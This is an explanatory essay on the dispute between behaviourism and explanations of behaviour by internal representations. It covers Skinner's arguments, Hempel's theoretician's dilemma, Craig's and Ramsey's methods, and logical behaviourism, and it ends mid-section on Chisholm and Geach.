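# Internal representations in the science of mind: the behaviourist objection and the physicalist constraint

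## The dispute and its terms

Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether a science of behaviour should use internal states to explain what animals and people do. The standard example is a hungry rat in a maze. Once a day, an experimenter puts the rat at the entrance and leaves food in a box at the far end. Everyone in the dispute accepts that the rat wanders into blind alleys on the first days and eventually runs to the food in a few seconds without a wrong turn.

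One explanation of a rat's run through a maze refers only to the rat's past and its surroundings: it has not eaten since yesterday, and it has turned left at the last junction more often because left turns there led to food on earlier days and right turns led to a wall. The rival explanation refers to something in the rat. It is hungry and has come to expect food at a certain place, so it runs there. Behaviourists defended the first kind of explanation. Cognitive scientists, whose field matured between about 1960 and 1985 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, mostly defend explanations that include expectations, maps, rules and memories. The same dispute arises about brains and trained neural networks, where researchers can now measure and alter some of the inner states directly.

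### Stimulus, response and reinforcement

A stimulus is an event in the environment that acts on an organism, such as a light, a smell or the sight of a junction. A response is something the organism does. Reinforcement is the strengthening of a response by what follows it. Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on, and food arrives. If the rat then becomes more likely to press the lever when the light is on, the light is the stimulus, the press is the response and the food is the reinforcer.

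In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described a case of conditioning in which every step is visible. The experimenter watches a hungry pigeon against a scale on the wall of its box and picks a height that the bird's head seldom reaches. Whenever the head rises above that line, the experimenter opens a food tray. The head starts to cross the line more often almost at once, and within a minute or two it seldom drops below it. Nobody can predict a response that has already happened, only further ones like it, so Skinner took as his unit the whole class of movements that pass the line. He called this class an operant, and the rise in its frequency operant conditioning. Ivan Pavlov, by contrast, rang a bell and gave a dog food regardless of what it did, until it salivated at the bell alone.

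"Reinforcement" in Skinner's sense refers to a change in the frequency of a response. Edward Thorndike, whose law of effect (1911) Skinner built on, still wrote of responses followed by "satisfaction to the animal" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*). Skinner dropped the reference to satisfaction. He also rejected the statement that the pigeon "learns that it will get food by stretching its neck", calling it an inaccurate report of what had happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives nearly the opposite description: animals in operant experiments learn about a relation between events, for example that pressing the lever while the light is on causes food to appear. Both descriptions fit the same data, but they differ over whether the animal has acquired information about the world, which is also the issue in the dispute about the rat.

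### What each behaviourism rules out

"Behaviourism" covers several positions. Most of the argument concerns strict behaviourism, the view that psychology should explain behaviour by environment and history alone, without appeal to inner states. Writers use the labels differently. Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, uses "radical behaviourism" for a doctrine that goes back to 1913 and bans inferred mental mechanisms, while Skinner used the phrase for his own philosophy. In this report, "radical behaviourism" always means Skinner's philosophy.

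John B. Watson launched behaviourism with *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913). He attacked introspection, the method by which trained observers reported on the elements of their own conscious experience. Watson complained that when one observer could not reproduce another's findings, psychologists blamed the observer's training, whereas a physicist would have looked for a fault in the apparatus. He wanted a psychology that aimed to predict and control behaviour and never used terms such as "consciousness", "mental states", "mind" or "imagery".

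Watson illustrated the change with an animal that learns to go to one of two coloured lights, where it gets food. A psychologist of the older school would ask whether the animal sees two colours or two greys, while Watson asked whether it responds to the difference in wavelength or in intensity, which control experiments can settle. He wanted to study people in the same way. He would let a human subject answer in words, but only as a short cut for a longer experiment with rewards and punishments.

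Methodological behaviourism is a rule about what psychologists may study and what they may cite in an explanation. It leaves open whether private mental states exist. Watson wrote that his plans led to "the ignoring of consciousness", and he declined to pursue the question further because it led into metaphysics. He also guessed that small movements of the speech muscles occur inside a person who is thinking, and that better instruments might one day record them.

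Watson would exclude the sentence "the rat expects food on the left" from psychology. A logical behaviourist would keep it and translate it. Logical behaviourism is the thesis that statements about minds mean the same as statements about actual and possible behaviour, and the philosophers Carl Hempel and Gilbert Ryle defended versions of it. The sentence about the rat would mean, roughly, that the rat will turn left when it is hungry, will go round an obstacle to reach the left arm, will search the left box if it finds it empty, and so on. A logical behaviourist can use mental words but cannot say that the expectation causes those tendencies. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, explains why with the example of jealousy. If a man's jealousy just is his tendency to behave jealously, it cannot also cause that tendency, since nothing causes itself.

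Clark Hull and Edward Tolman, the leading neobehaviourists, put something back between stimulus and response. In the notation of the Internet Encyclopedia, the older formula was

S → R

and Hull's was

S & O → R

where O stands for conditions of the organism. Hull's conditions included drive and habit strength. Two rats at the same junction can then behave differently because one of them ate an hour ago and has the lower drive. Psychologists called such terms intervening variables: they summarise relations between what the experimenter does to the animal and what the animal then does. The neobehaviourists' rule was accordingly looser than Watson's. They admitted inner terms, provided that the theorist tied each one to observations.

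Hull and Tolman disagreed about what happens between stimulus and response. Hull compared the brain to an "automatic switchboard" that routes incoming impulses to muscles and glands. Tolman compared it to a control room where incoming impulses are made into a map. Historians and cognitive scientists usually read Tolman's "cognitive maps" of 1948 as real representations in the rat, and therefore as an early break with behaviourism. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) argues that Tolman never made that break. Part of the evidence is a 1959 passage in which Tolman called his concepts "merely an aid to thinking" and said that all anyone really sees are the independent and dependent variables. The passage is hard to reconcile with the usual reading, though it dates from eleven years after the article on maps. If Delmore is right, Tolman's claim that a rat "expects" food means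 only that psychologists predict the rat's behaviour better when their theory includes an expectancy.

Skinner accepted that inner events exist, though critics often say he denied them. They misdescribe his radical behaviourism more often than any other version of behaviourism. In *About Behaviorism* (1974) he listed twenty things that people say about behaviourism and declared them all wrong. The first was that it ignores consciousness, feelings and states of mind. He had already written in a 1945 paper, which became chapter 28 of his *Cumulative Record*, that his toothache was "just as physical as my typewriter, though not public".

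The remark about the toothache depends on keeping the distinction between public and private events separate from the distinction between the physical and the mental. Methodological behaviourists accepted the first distinction and confined psychology to public events, which Skinner, in the same chapter, said "was never good behaviorism". He rejected the idea of a separate mental realm, so he regarded toothaches and silent thoughts as physical events inside the skin that a science could deal with. He treated thinking as behaviour, open to the same analysis as lever-pressing.

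Skinner denied that private events are the causes a science of behaviour should seek. On his 1974 account, what people feel just before they act is a "collateral product" of their genetic and environmental history, and that history explains the act. He had written in the 1953 book that the objection to inner states in general "is not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant" to a functional analysis, meaning an account of behaviour as a function of external conditions. His reason was that anyone who explains behaviour by thirst or anxiety must still explain what produced the thirst or anxiety. He ruled out explanations by neural states as well as felt ones, so in this respect he excluded more than Watson did. He left the nervous system to physiologists and expected them to describe it fully one day.

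### Internal states, representations and physicalism

An internal state is a condition of a system that, together with the present stimulus, determines what the system does next. A thermostat's setting is an internal state, because in a room at 18 degrees, a thermostat set to 20 turns the heating on and one set to 16 does not. Skinner accepted internal states in this minimal sense. He wrote in 1974 that an organism "behaves as it does because of its current structure", and a trained pigeon must differ physically in some way from an untrained one.

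A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides the system accordingly. A road map can also stand for something and be wrong about it. Suppose it shows a bridge north of a town, but a flood has since carried the bridge away. A driver who relies on the map will reach the river with no way across. The paper and ink are the map's vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing. Its content is what it represents, that a bridge crosses the river north of the town. The same content can have another vehicle, such as a pattern of electric charge in the memory of a self-driving car. There the map is an internal state of the car, unlike a paper map on the passenger seat. Vehicle and content also have different properties. For example, a brain state with the content that food is on the left need not be on the left side of the brain.

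It is less clear whether a thermostat represents anything. The dial setting does not describe the room. In older models a metal strip bends as the room warms, and philosophers disagree about whether the bend represents the temperature or merely responds to it.

In the rat's case, the vehicle would be some pattern of activity or connections in its brain, and the content would be that food lies at the end of the left arm. If the experimenter moves the food overnight, that state is false, but the rat will still run left. A rat with only a strengthened habit of turning left at the junction would do the same. Experimenters therefore cannot tell from an ordinary run which explanation is right, and have to change the maze or the reward to test between them.

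Neither the definition nor the example requires the rat to be conscious of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes a representation as an object with semantic properties, such as content, reference and truth. It includes the "subpersonal" representations of cognitive science, which need not correspond to any thought or feeling that a person could report. Watson's ban was aimed at private experience and introspective reports. The Internet Encyclopedia entry on behaviourism observes that the computational processes of cognitive science would be public and objective, and so not what Watson banned. Skinner's restriction does cover them, because he objected to any explanation that stops at an inner state, conscious or not.

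Physicalism is the thesis that everything, including the mind, is physical or consists entirely of physical things. A physicalist theory of behaviour may therefore posit only inner states that the body or machine could physically be in. Skinner accepted this constraint, and so do most cognitive theorists, since they hope to explain mental states by features of the brain. The dispute over the rat is mostly among people who agree that it has no nonphysical mind.

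### Three questions about the rat's expectation

Arguments about inner states often confuse questions that can have different answers. One is whether explaining behaviour requires inner states. Skinner thought it did not. His critics reply that behaviour depends on how the animal or person represents a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on behaviourism gives the example that years of reinforcement for eating ice cream will have no effect on someone who does not recognise the thing in front of them as ice cream.

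Another question is whether the states are physically admissible. A theory might predict the rat's turns perfectly and still require something no brain could contain, such as a small observer who sits inside and reads the map. A subtler worry is that a state's content, or what it is about, seems to depend on things outside the head, such as where the food is and how the state came about, whereas its effects on the muscles depend on its physical structure. According to the entry on mental representation, the philosopher Stephen Stich concluded from this in 1983 that content should play no part in a scientific psychology. He later changed his mind on several of these issues.

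A further question is whether success in explanation is a reason to believe that the states exist. Someone can find expectations useful, even indispensable, without believing that they exist, as Tolman did on Delmore's reading. Skinner, by contrast, granted that inner events exist and are physical, but saw no need for them in his explanations. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske argue that everyday explanations by belief and desire work so well, and are so hard to do without, that they commit us to the existence of beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett grants that such explanations are true and indispensable, but denies that this is enough to commit us to the existence of those states.

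## The argument that science can leave inner states out

Skinner agreed that training changes something inside a rat, so he had to show that psychologists lose nothing by leaving that change out of their explanations. He tried to do so from his work with rats and pigeons in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950), and added a more abstract argument in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953). In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), the philosopher Carl Hempel asked whether this kind of reasoning would eliminate theoretical terms from every science. He concluded that it would not, though his reasons apply better to the general problem than to Skinner's own position.

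### Skinner's case against theories of learning

Skinner used the word "theory" narrowly, to mean an explanation of observed behaviour by events "at some other level of observation", which the theorist describes in different terms and measures, if at all, in different dimensions. He did not count a guess about the result of an experiment, or the assumption that nature is orderly. An explanation of why a dog salivates at a bell is a theory in this sense if it appeals to changes at the synapses, to mental events such as expecting food, or to constructs that theorists define through behaviour but never observe. Skinner asked whether the study of learning needs such theories, but did not claim that they are bad science.

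Skinner objected that if thirst or anxiety explains behaviour, someone must still explain the thirst or anxiety, and the same objection applies to expectancy. He thought an expectancy "at least equally complex and probably more difficult" to account for than the learned behaviour. The objection is weak if it only means that something is left unexplained, since that is true of every explanation. Skinner's own explanation by past reinforcement leaves open why food reinforces anything, and he classed attempts to answer that question as theories too. His objection is stronger as a criticism of psychologists' habits. He thought that once they explain behaviour by an expectancy, they stop looking for the conditions that produced the expectancy.

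Skinner also thought that theories waste effort, because most are eventually abandoned, along with most of the research designed to test them. The usual reply is that research without a theory would be aimless. Skinner answered that most scientists do not work by testing hypotheses, and that an experimenter can look for orderly changes in behaviour and relate them to conditions he can vary. He offered his own laboratory as an example of this approach, but did not estimate how much work theories had wasted.

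The most original part of the paper is about measurement. Skinner argued that psychologists turn to inner constructs when nothing they measure changes in the way they think learning should. A rat does not press a lever harder and harder as it learns, and the proportion of right turns in a maze gives no continuous record for a single animal. Reaction time is no better as a measure. Skinner's pigeons pecked a disc about a third of a second after a signal. When he fed them more, they sometimes did not peck at all, but when they did, the delay was about the same. A theorist with data like these may use theory as what Skinner called "a refuge from the data", and decide that the real learning happens somewhere else, in the strength of a bond or a habit.

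As expected, the rate at which an animal repeats a response rises as the animal learns, falls when food stops coming, and varies with hunger. The rate can vary by a factor of about 1000, and it changes smoothly enough in one animal that the experimenter need not average over many. A pigeon can keep up four or five thousand responses an hour for as long as fifteen hours. Skinner also tested pigeons that had not seen a patterned key for four years. The bird that responded most struck the key within two seconds, at the exact spot where pecks had once brought food. It made about 700 responses in the next hour, between a quarter and a half of what he would have expected without the delay. Skinner thought that with a measure like this, psychologists can study the probability of a response directly and have little need for terms such as "strength of bond" or "expectancy", which only express that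 probability in an easier form to picture.

Skinner attacked one construct in detail. When food stops coming, a trained animal responds less and less, which psychologists call extinction. Some explained the decline by "reaction inhibition", a suppressing state that builds up as the animal responds, and faster when responding takes effort. Skinner put a pigeon in a jacket that left only its head and neck free, and moved it nearer to the key or farther away. If hard pecks built up inhibition, the bird should have stayed slow for a while after he moved it back to an easy position, but its rate changed at once.

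He suspected that the decline came partly from novelty, because a bird whose pecks never bring food is in a different situation from the one in which it learned. He therefore trained pigeons with irregular gaps between rewards, some longer than 21 minutes, before stopping the food altogether. One bird then made more than 6,000 unrewarded responses with little change in rate.

These results are strong evidence against reaction inhibition, at least in that form. They are much weaker evidence against expectancy, because none of the experiments compared an explanation that used expectancy with one that didn't. Skinner had also chosen the apparatus to suit the measure. A rat that runs a maze once a day has no meaningful rate of responding, and for such cases he proposed only to extend the notion of probability. Skinner himself wrote that his experiments on choice and matching did not prove theories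 of learning unnecessary.

### The causal chain

The argument of 1953 does not depend on any particular measure. An animal goes without water, which produces an inner condition, thirst, and the thirst makes it drink. Skinner allowed for the possibility of a "weak spot" in this chain, where deprivation does not fix the thirst or thirst does not fix the drinking. If there is no weak spot, he argued, deprivation and drinking must be lawfully related to each other. A psychologist can then study drinking as a function of deprivation and avoid "many tiresome and exhausting digressions". In symbols:

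thirst = f(deprivation)

drinking = g(thirst)

therefore drinking = g(f(deprivation))

If each hour without water adds two units of thirst, and each unit makes the animal drink 5 millilitres more, then each hour adds 10 millilitres to what it drinks. Anyone who knows this last figure can predict how much more the animal will drink after a given number of hours without referring to thirst.

The mathematics is correct, but the combined function is useful only to someone who has found it and also knows the animal's history. Skinner saw that needing the history was a difficulty. He granted that a psychologist with independent information about thirst could predict drinking without knowing the history, and that such information would even be preferable, since thirst is a present condition and the deprivation may lie in the past. But he thought that psychologists seldom had it. Often they inferred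 thirst from the drinking and then used it to explain the drinking, which he rightly called spurious. Or they inferred it from the deprivation, in which case they needed the history anyway. And no one at the time could change an animal's thirst except from outside, by withholding water, adding salt to its food and so on.

Clark Hull had already asked in 1943 why psychologists should use several equations where one would do. According to Hempel, Hull found it hard to believe that a stimulus in a past training session could act on the rat now, long after it had ceased. He reasoned that whatever moves the rat must exist when the rat moves, and he called it "habit strength". Tolman and Kenneth Spence answered instead that the single equation would be too complex for anyone to think of all at once, so psychologists have to discover it in pieces.

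Skinner could accept Hull's premise and still deny that psychologists have to mention whatever in the rat carries the effects of its training. Tolman and Spence's answer is harder for him to set aside, because the causal-chain argument does not settle the empirical question of whether people can find the laws that connect history with behaviour without breaking those laws into steps.

### The dilemma and the rat's expectation

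Nothing in this reasoning is special to psychology. An astronomer also starts from instrument readings, goes on to statements about masses and forces, and ends with a prediction of further readings. Hempel therefore put the argument in a general form, which he called the theoretician's dilemma:

1. If the terms of a theory serve their purpose, they establish definite connections among things that people can observe. A law that connects those observable things directly could then replace them, so they are unnecessary.
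2. If the terms do not serve their purpose, they are surely unnecessary.
3. The terms either serve their purpose or they do not.

The conclusion is that the theoretical terms of any theory are unnecessary. Only the first premise is open to serious doubt, and in some cases it is plainly true. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" has exceptions, such as very heavy woods and hollow iron balls. A better law is that a solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Hempel defines specific gravity for this example as weight divided by volume, so replacing the term with "weight divided by volume" keeps every prediction.

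One could defend the first premise by defining every theoretical term by observations. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish offered such a definition in 1946 for "the rat expects food at location L". It describes a test in which experimenters take a rat that has gone without food, put it on a path they have trained it on, and block the way. Other paths lead off, and one of them points straight at L. By this definition, "the rat expects food at L" means that, if all these conditions hold, the rat will run down the path that points at L.

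The problem is the word "if". In standard logic, a statement of the form "if C, then E" is false only when C is true and E is false. A rat asleep in its cage that has never seen the maze does not meet the test conditions, so the "if" statement is true of it and, by the definition, it expects food at L. It also expects food at every other place where nobody has tested it. Tolman and his colleagues added that a rat does not expect food at L if, under the same conditions, it will not take the path. If this addition is read in the same way, the sleeping rat both expects food at L and does not expect it.

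They obviously meant something stronger, that the rat is in a state which *would* cause it to take the path if anyone ran the test. Hempel did not think that philosophers understood causal necessity well enough in 1958 for a definition to rely on it. He preferred a repair that Rudolf Carnap had proposed in the 1930s, the reduction sentence. With C(x) for "rat x is in the test", E(x) for "x takes the path that points at L" and Q(x) for "x expects food at L", the two proposals are:

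operational definition: Q(x) means the same as "if C(x), then E(x)"

reduction sentence: if C(x), then Q(x) exactly when E(x)

The reduction sentence gives the term a meaning only for rats in the test. A tested rat expects food at L if and only if it takes the path. The sentence implies nothing about the sleeping rat, which seems right. Psychologists can add reduction sentences for other tests.

The second test, however, makes the term more than an abbreviation. Suppose psychologists also stipulate that a hungry rat released on the far side of the room expects food at L if and only if it heads for L. The two reduction sentences then imply that a rat that has taken the path pointing at L would also head for L from the far side. The two stipulations together therefore make a factual prediction about rats, which could be false.

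Carnap's repair therefore doesn't allow theoretical terms to be translated away, because a partial specification of meaning gives no phrase that can replace "expects food" wherever it occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science*, Carnap's acceptance of theoretical terms amounted to giving up an essential tenet of early logical empiricism, his own movement. Nobody had full definitions for most terms in use, though Hempel found no conclusive argument that such definitions are impossible, or that they are always available.

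### Removing the terms without defining them

The first premise can survive the failure of definitions, because logicians know two ways to remove a theoretical term without defining it. A toy theory with two statements will do to explain them:

- A rat that has found food at L ten days in a row expects food at L.
- A hungry rat that expects food at L runs towards L when someone releases it.

Together, the two statements imply that a hungry rat that has found food at L ten days in a row will run towards L when released, and this conclusion does not contain the word "expects". The same can be done for a whole theory by collecting every statement that follows from it and contains only observational words. This collection yields every deductive prediction that the theory yields. If the theory and the report "this rat is hungry and has found food at L ten days in a row" together imply "it will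 run towards L", then the theory alone implies "if this rat is hungry and has found food at L ten days in a row, it will run towards L". That statement contains only observational words, so it is in the collection. The same reasoning works for any other report and prediction.

Although the collection is infinite, the logician William Craig proved in 1953 that it can always be stated as a theory with axioms that a reader can recognise, under conditions that practically every scientific theory meets. A machine can work through all possible proofs from the original theory and list the consequences that contain no theoretical terms. This produces a first observational consequence, a second and so on without end. The list alone does not let anyone recognise an axiom, because a statement that has not appeared after a million steps may still appear later.

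Craig's trick is to repeat each statement as many times as its place in the list. The second statement becomes "A and A", the third becomes "B and B and B", and the five-hundredth is repeated 500 times. Repeating a statement does not change what it implies, so the new list has the same consequences as the old one. To check whether a statement repeated 500 times is on the new list, a reader runs the machine to the five-hundredth entry and compares the two. The repeated statements can therefore serve as the axioms of a theory that has no theoretical terms and makes the same deductive predictions as the original theory.

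The other method comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. It replaces each theoretical term with a variable and puts "there is" at the front. The toy theory becomes the single sentence "There is some state such that a rat that has found food at L ten days in a row is in it, and a hungry rat in that state runs towards L when someone releases it." This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. It too has the same observational consequences as the original theory, and Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (2)* points out that it is much easier to handle than Craig's infinite list.

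Hempel thought that Ramsey's method removes the names of theoretical entities but not the commitment to their existence. The word "expects" is gone, but anyone who asserts the Ramsey sentence still asserts that the rat is in some state that connects its training with its running, so the method would not help a strict behaviourist.

That depends on what counts as a state. If any way of classifying rats will do, then "having found food at L ten days in a row" is a state that makes the toy sentence true, provided that rats with this history do run towards L when hungry. The sentence then adds nothing to the observed regularity. This is an instance of the Newman objection. *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* credits its use against Ramsey sentences to Demopoulos and Friedman, who argued in 1985 that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true, roughly, if the theory gets the observations right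 and the world contains enough things. So Hempel's verdict holds only if "state" means a real condition of the animal. Benetréau-Dupin (2011) disagrees with Hempel, arguing that Ramsey sentences suit an empiricist well. On this view, a theoretical term has empirical meaning if it constrains what people can observe, and nobody has to believe in a corresponding entity.

### White phosphorus

Craig's theorem is a precise, proven version of the dilemma's first premise. Hempel accepted the proof but denied that scientists should therefore give up theoretical terms. Craig's axioms organise nothing, since in effect every observational consequence of the theory becomes an axiom. There are always infinitely many of them, even when a few would be enough. Craig himself wrote that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". Hempel added that without theoretical terms, scientists would lose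 a source of ideas for further research.

These objections all concern convenience. Hempel's more important objection is that scientists also use theories for inductive predictions, where the evidence makes the conclusion probable without implying it. His example is a deliberately simple theory with seven statements. Five give observable symptoms of white phosphorus: it smells like garlic, it dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and it burns the skin. None of the symptoms is proof, because other substances have some of them. The sixth statement is that white phosphorus has an ignition temperature of 30 °C. The seventh is that anything with this ignition temperature bursts into flame when the air around it is warmer than 30 °C.

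No observation could contradict this theory. In a world with no white phosphorus and nothing else that has an ignition temperature of 30 °C, all seven statements would be true no matter which things smelled of garlic or caught fire, because the statements are only about those two kinds of thing. So the theory's only observational consequences are truths of logic, such as "either this lump smells of garlic or it does not". Applying Craig's method to the theory yields only these truths. The Ramsey sentence is no more informative if any property is allowed, since a property that nothing has would make it true.

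Yet a chemist can use the theory to predict one observation from others. Suppose she finds that a lump has all five symptoms. Since these occur independently of one another in other substances, finding them together is good evidence that the lump is white phosphorus. If it is, its ignition temperature is 30 °C, and it will burst into flame in warm enough air. Only the inference from the symptoms to the substance is uncertain, and she could not make it with Craig's version, which contains no statement about the substance.

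A behaviourist might reply that somebody must have come to believe the sixth statement by heating samples identified by their symptoms, so we could say directly that things with all five symptoms have so far burst into flame above 30 °C. Where such records exist, this is a fair reply. Hempel refuted the claim that a theory's own observational consequences can do everything the theory does, but he left open whether a scientist who never used the word "phosphorus" could reach the same prediction in some other way.

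Often, though, the records will not exist. One laboratory may have identified its samples by their smell and their solubility in ether, and another by skin burns and turpentine. Perhaps nobody has checked all five symptoms on one lump and then heated it. The chemist can still combine the two sets of results because she believes both are about the same substance. Without that belief, she would only have results about two different collections of lumps.

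### How much of this touches Skinner

Hempel quoted Skinner's causal-chain argument as a general statement of his own dilemma, but Skinner's argument is about which events depend on which, while the dilemma is about which statements follow from which. Skinner wanted psychologists not to build a theory of expectancy at all, rather than to complete one and then remove the word. Craig's endless axioms are therefore not an objection to his position. Craig's theorem does not support his position either, because someone must already have the theory with its theoretical terms before the method can produce a version without them, and the method does not help anyone find laws about behaviour from scratch.

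Radical behaviourists also object to the way Hempel set up the problem. Moore (2013), in *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It*, argues that the usual division between observational and theoretical terms depends on a mistaken picture of words as symbols that stand for things. On Skinner's account, the meaning of a psychologist's word "expectancy" lies in the circumstances that lead him to say it. This changes less than Moore suggests, because one can still ask what psychologists can predict when they use the word, and whether they could predict it without it.

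Hempel's point about simplicity applies to Skinner, who said in 1950 that he hoped for a formal account of the data in "a minimal number of terms". Skinner's own example of drinking shows how a term for an inner state can simplify an account. In the 1953 book he noted that we can make someone drink by withholding water, making him sweat or putting salt in his food. Loss of blood has the same effect. Suppose that a thirsty animal differs from others in five ways, such as how fast it presses a lever for water and how much bitterness it tolerates. Psychologists who do not mention thirst must then measure twenty relations, one between each of the four causes and each of the five effects. If they include thirst, they need to measure only nine, four from the causes to thirst and five from thirst to its effects.

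Referring to an inner state of thirst simplifies the account only if the causes of thirst are interchangeable, so that an animal made thirsty by salt and one made equally thirsty by heat behave alike in all five respects. That is another factual claim that could be false. Even if it is true, Skinner could accept the shorter account and treat "thirst" as a summary of an animal's history, so simplicity alone does not force him to admit an inner cause.

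Inductive prediction is a greater difficulty for Skinner. A chemist who does not know where a lump came from can identify it as white phosphorus by its garlic smell, which is a symptom and not a cause. Psychologists are often in the same position. If a stray dog pants, has dry gums and licks wet stones, an observer who knows nothing about its last few days can infer that it is thirsty and predict that it will drink even unpleasantly bitter water. Skinner called it spurious to infer thirst from drinking and then explain the drinking by the thirst. The inference about the dog is different because it starts from several independent signs and predicts some other behaviour. It supplies the information about a present condition that Skinner said he would prefer if he could get it. He had not considered that several unreliable signs might together provide it.

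Skinner answered that prediction was only half of what he wanted. In a 1974 passage quoted in Hayes and Brownstein's *Mentalism, Behavior-Behavior Relations, and a Behavior-Analytic View of the Purposes of Science* (1986), he granted that traits allow psychologists to predict one kind of behaviour from another, but called them useless for control. Hayes and Brownstein built a defence of his whole position on this. They argue that a scientist who wants to change an animal's behaviour always acts from outside the animal, so a rule that begins with one of the animal's own states does not tell her what to do. They add that control is also a check on prediction, since two events can occur together by coincidence. An experimenter finds out which one matters by changing one and leaving the other alone.

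Peter Killeen objected that every causal analysis stops somewhere short of the ultimate cause, so psychologists may as well stop at a mental state. Hayes and Brownstein reply that the analysis should stop at a cause that someone could, at least in principle, act on. For anyone who shares their aims, this is a good reason to trace the causes back as far as deprivation, though not to go further. They admit that other scientists have other aims and that neither side can prove its aims correct.

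Psychologists also lose least by Craig's method when their aim is control, because any instruction that follows from a theory, such as "withhold water for a day and the rat will drink", contains only observational words and so stays in the collection. But they first have to discover what to do, and an inner state can help with that. Skinner mentioned that, according to physiologists, several of the ways to make an animal drink raise the concentration of the fluids in its body. A researcher who knows this can work out that an injection of strong salt solution should make the animal drink too, even if nobody has tried it. She would have much less reason to expect this if she had only a list of the methods already known to work.

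Skinner's case also depended on what experimenters could do in 1953. He wrote that they had no way to alter neural processes directly at the right moment in a behaving animal, and that even if they found one, they would still have to study the many cases in which people control behaviour through the environment. That is true, but it is a reason to study both the environment and the inner state. Hayes and Brownstein go further than they may have intended. They call a variable "external" if it lies outside behaviour, even if it is inside the skin, and they would call any event that in principle directly allows both prediction and control an "environmental variable". By that standard, a brain state that an experimenter can set at will, with predictable effects on what the animal does next, is an environmental variable, and a radical behaviourist has no reason to leave it out.

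## Translating talk of minds into talk of behaviour

Skinner wanted psychologists to do without words like "expectation" and "thirst", while logical behaviourists hoped to keep such words and translate them into descriptions of behaviour. The first detailed arguments that such a translation must exist date from the 1930s.

### Carnap, Hempel and the test of a sentence

As logical positivists, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel held that a factual sentence has no meaning if nobody could test it. They used "physicalism" to mean a thesis about language, that every meaningful sentence of science can be translated into sentences about physical things, which anyone can check. Carnap applied this thesis to psychology in *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932). He asked psychologists only to accept that a translation exists, not to talk like physicists.

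Carnap compared the sentence "Mr. A is now excited" with the statement that a wooden support is very firm. On his view, "firm" means that the wood has a physical structure that bears a slight load without visible bending. It does not mean that the wood has a certain shape and colour, because people often judge firmness from these and can be wrong. In the same way, "A is excited" means that A's body, and especially his nervous system, has a certain structure. A's pulse and breathing are fast, and if someone questions him he will answer vehemently and not very sensibly. Nobody has to know the details of either structure to refer to it.

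Most psychologists of the time would have objected that excitement is something further, a state of consciousness that accompanies the state of the body. Carnap thought this was like saying that firmness is a hidden force that accompanies the structure of the wood. His argument was roughly this:

1. A sentence says no more than what people can test about it.
2. People can test whether someone else is excited only by observing that person's body, including the sounds it makes.
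3. The same observations test the sentence about the structure of the body.
4. So the two sentences say the same thing.

Carnap held that people understand Mr. A's statement "I was angry yesterday" only if they know what would test it. Simply asking Mr. A does not avoid this requirement, because people have to understand his answer before they can believe it. Carnap thought a meaningless sentence would stay meaningless whether A spoke it or it appeared in bright letters in the sky.

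In a 1935 paper, Hempel analysed the sentence "Paul has a toothache" by listing the circumstances in which people would count it as verified. Paul weeps and makes certain gestures. When asked what is wrong, he says that he has a toothache. An examination reveals a decayed tooth with exposed pulp. His blood pressure and digestion change in certain ways, and certain processes occur in his central nervous system. Everything on the list is physical, and Hempel regarded the sentence as an abbreviation of the whole list. A boy who fakes a toothache can produce the tears and the words but not the rest, so the translation distinguishes him from Paul.

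Blood pressure and the nervous system are surprising items in a theory usually called logical behaviourism, and nobody learns about blood pressure by learning what "toothache" means. Crawford, in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*, concludes that Carnap and Hempel never offered definitions in the ordinary sense. By "translation" they meant a link that could rest on a law of nature, which scientists have to discover. Crawford quotes a 1933 letter in which Carnap describes in this way the link between a sentence about someone's visual image of a house and a sentence about the electrochemical condition of that person's body.

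This is good evidence of how Carnap expected scientists to find particular translations. But he thought a translation must exist because of the argument above, whose first step is a claim about meaning that no experiment supports. He soon weakened that claim. In *Testability and Meaning* he pointed out that even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies infinitely many predictions, so nobody can verify it completely. No finite list of tests therefore captures the full meaning of a sentence, whether it is about paper or toothache. By 1938, as Crawford reports, Carnap denied that outward symptoms could define "angry", because a person with strong self-control might suppress them.

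### Ryle's dispositions

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) drew little on physics. Ryle attacked the "ghost in the machine", his name for the idea that the mind is a hidden place where events occur that cause the body to move. On his account, to say that a skater believes the ice is thin is to say that the skater is prone to skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other people, rather than to report a hidden event. Ryle treated the belief as a disposition, like the brittleness of glass, though a belief can show itself in many more ways than brittleness, which shows mostly in breaking.

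Carnap thought that a sentence about a disposition asserts that the body has a certain structure. Ryle thought it only entitles people to draw inferences, for instance that the skater will keep near the bank. Crawford emphasises that Ryle did not try to keep mental words out of his descriptions. "Warily" and "imagine accidents" are not terms of physics, and Ryle agreed that physics, chemistry and physiology alone cannot describe thinking and purposive action. This makes his account more plausible than a translation into physics, but less useful to a strict behaviourist.

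Ryle's account is least convincing for experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, U. T. Place disputed its application to consciousness, sensation and mental imagery in 1954. A skater who pictures himself falling through the ice is doing something at that moment, not merely prone to do something.

All these accounts appealed partly because the alternative seemed to be a nonphysical mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* credits Fodor with showing in 1968 that mental states can be inner causes of behaviour and still be physical, so one can reject behaviourism without accepting a nonphysical mind. Carnap's argument does not rule out such inner causes, since his own translations included structures in the nervous system.

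### Beliefs that depend on desires

In 1957 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each argued that translations into behaviour go round in a circle. For the belief that it is raining, the argument runs:

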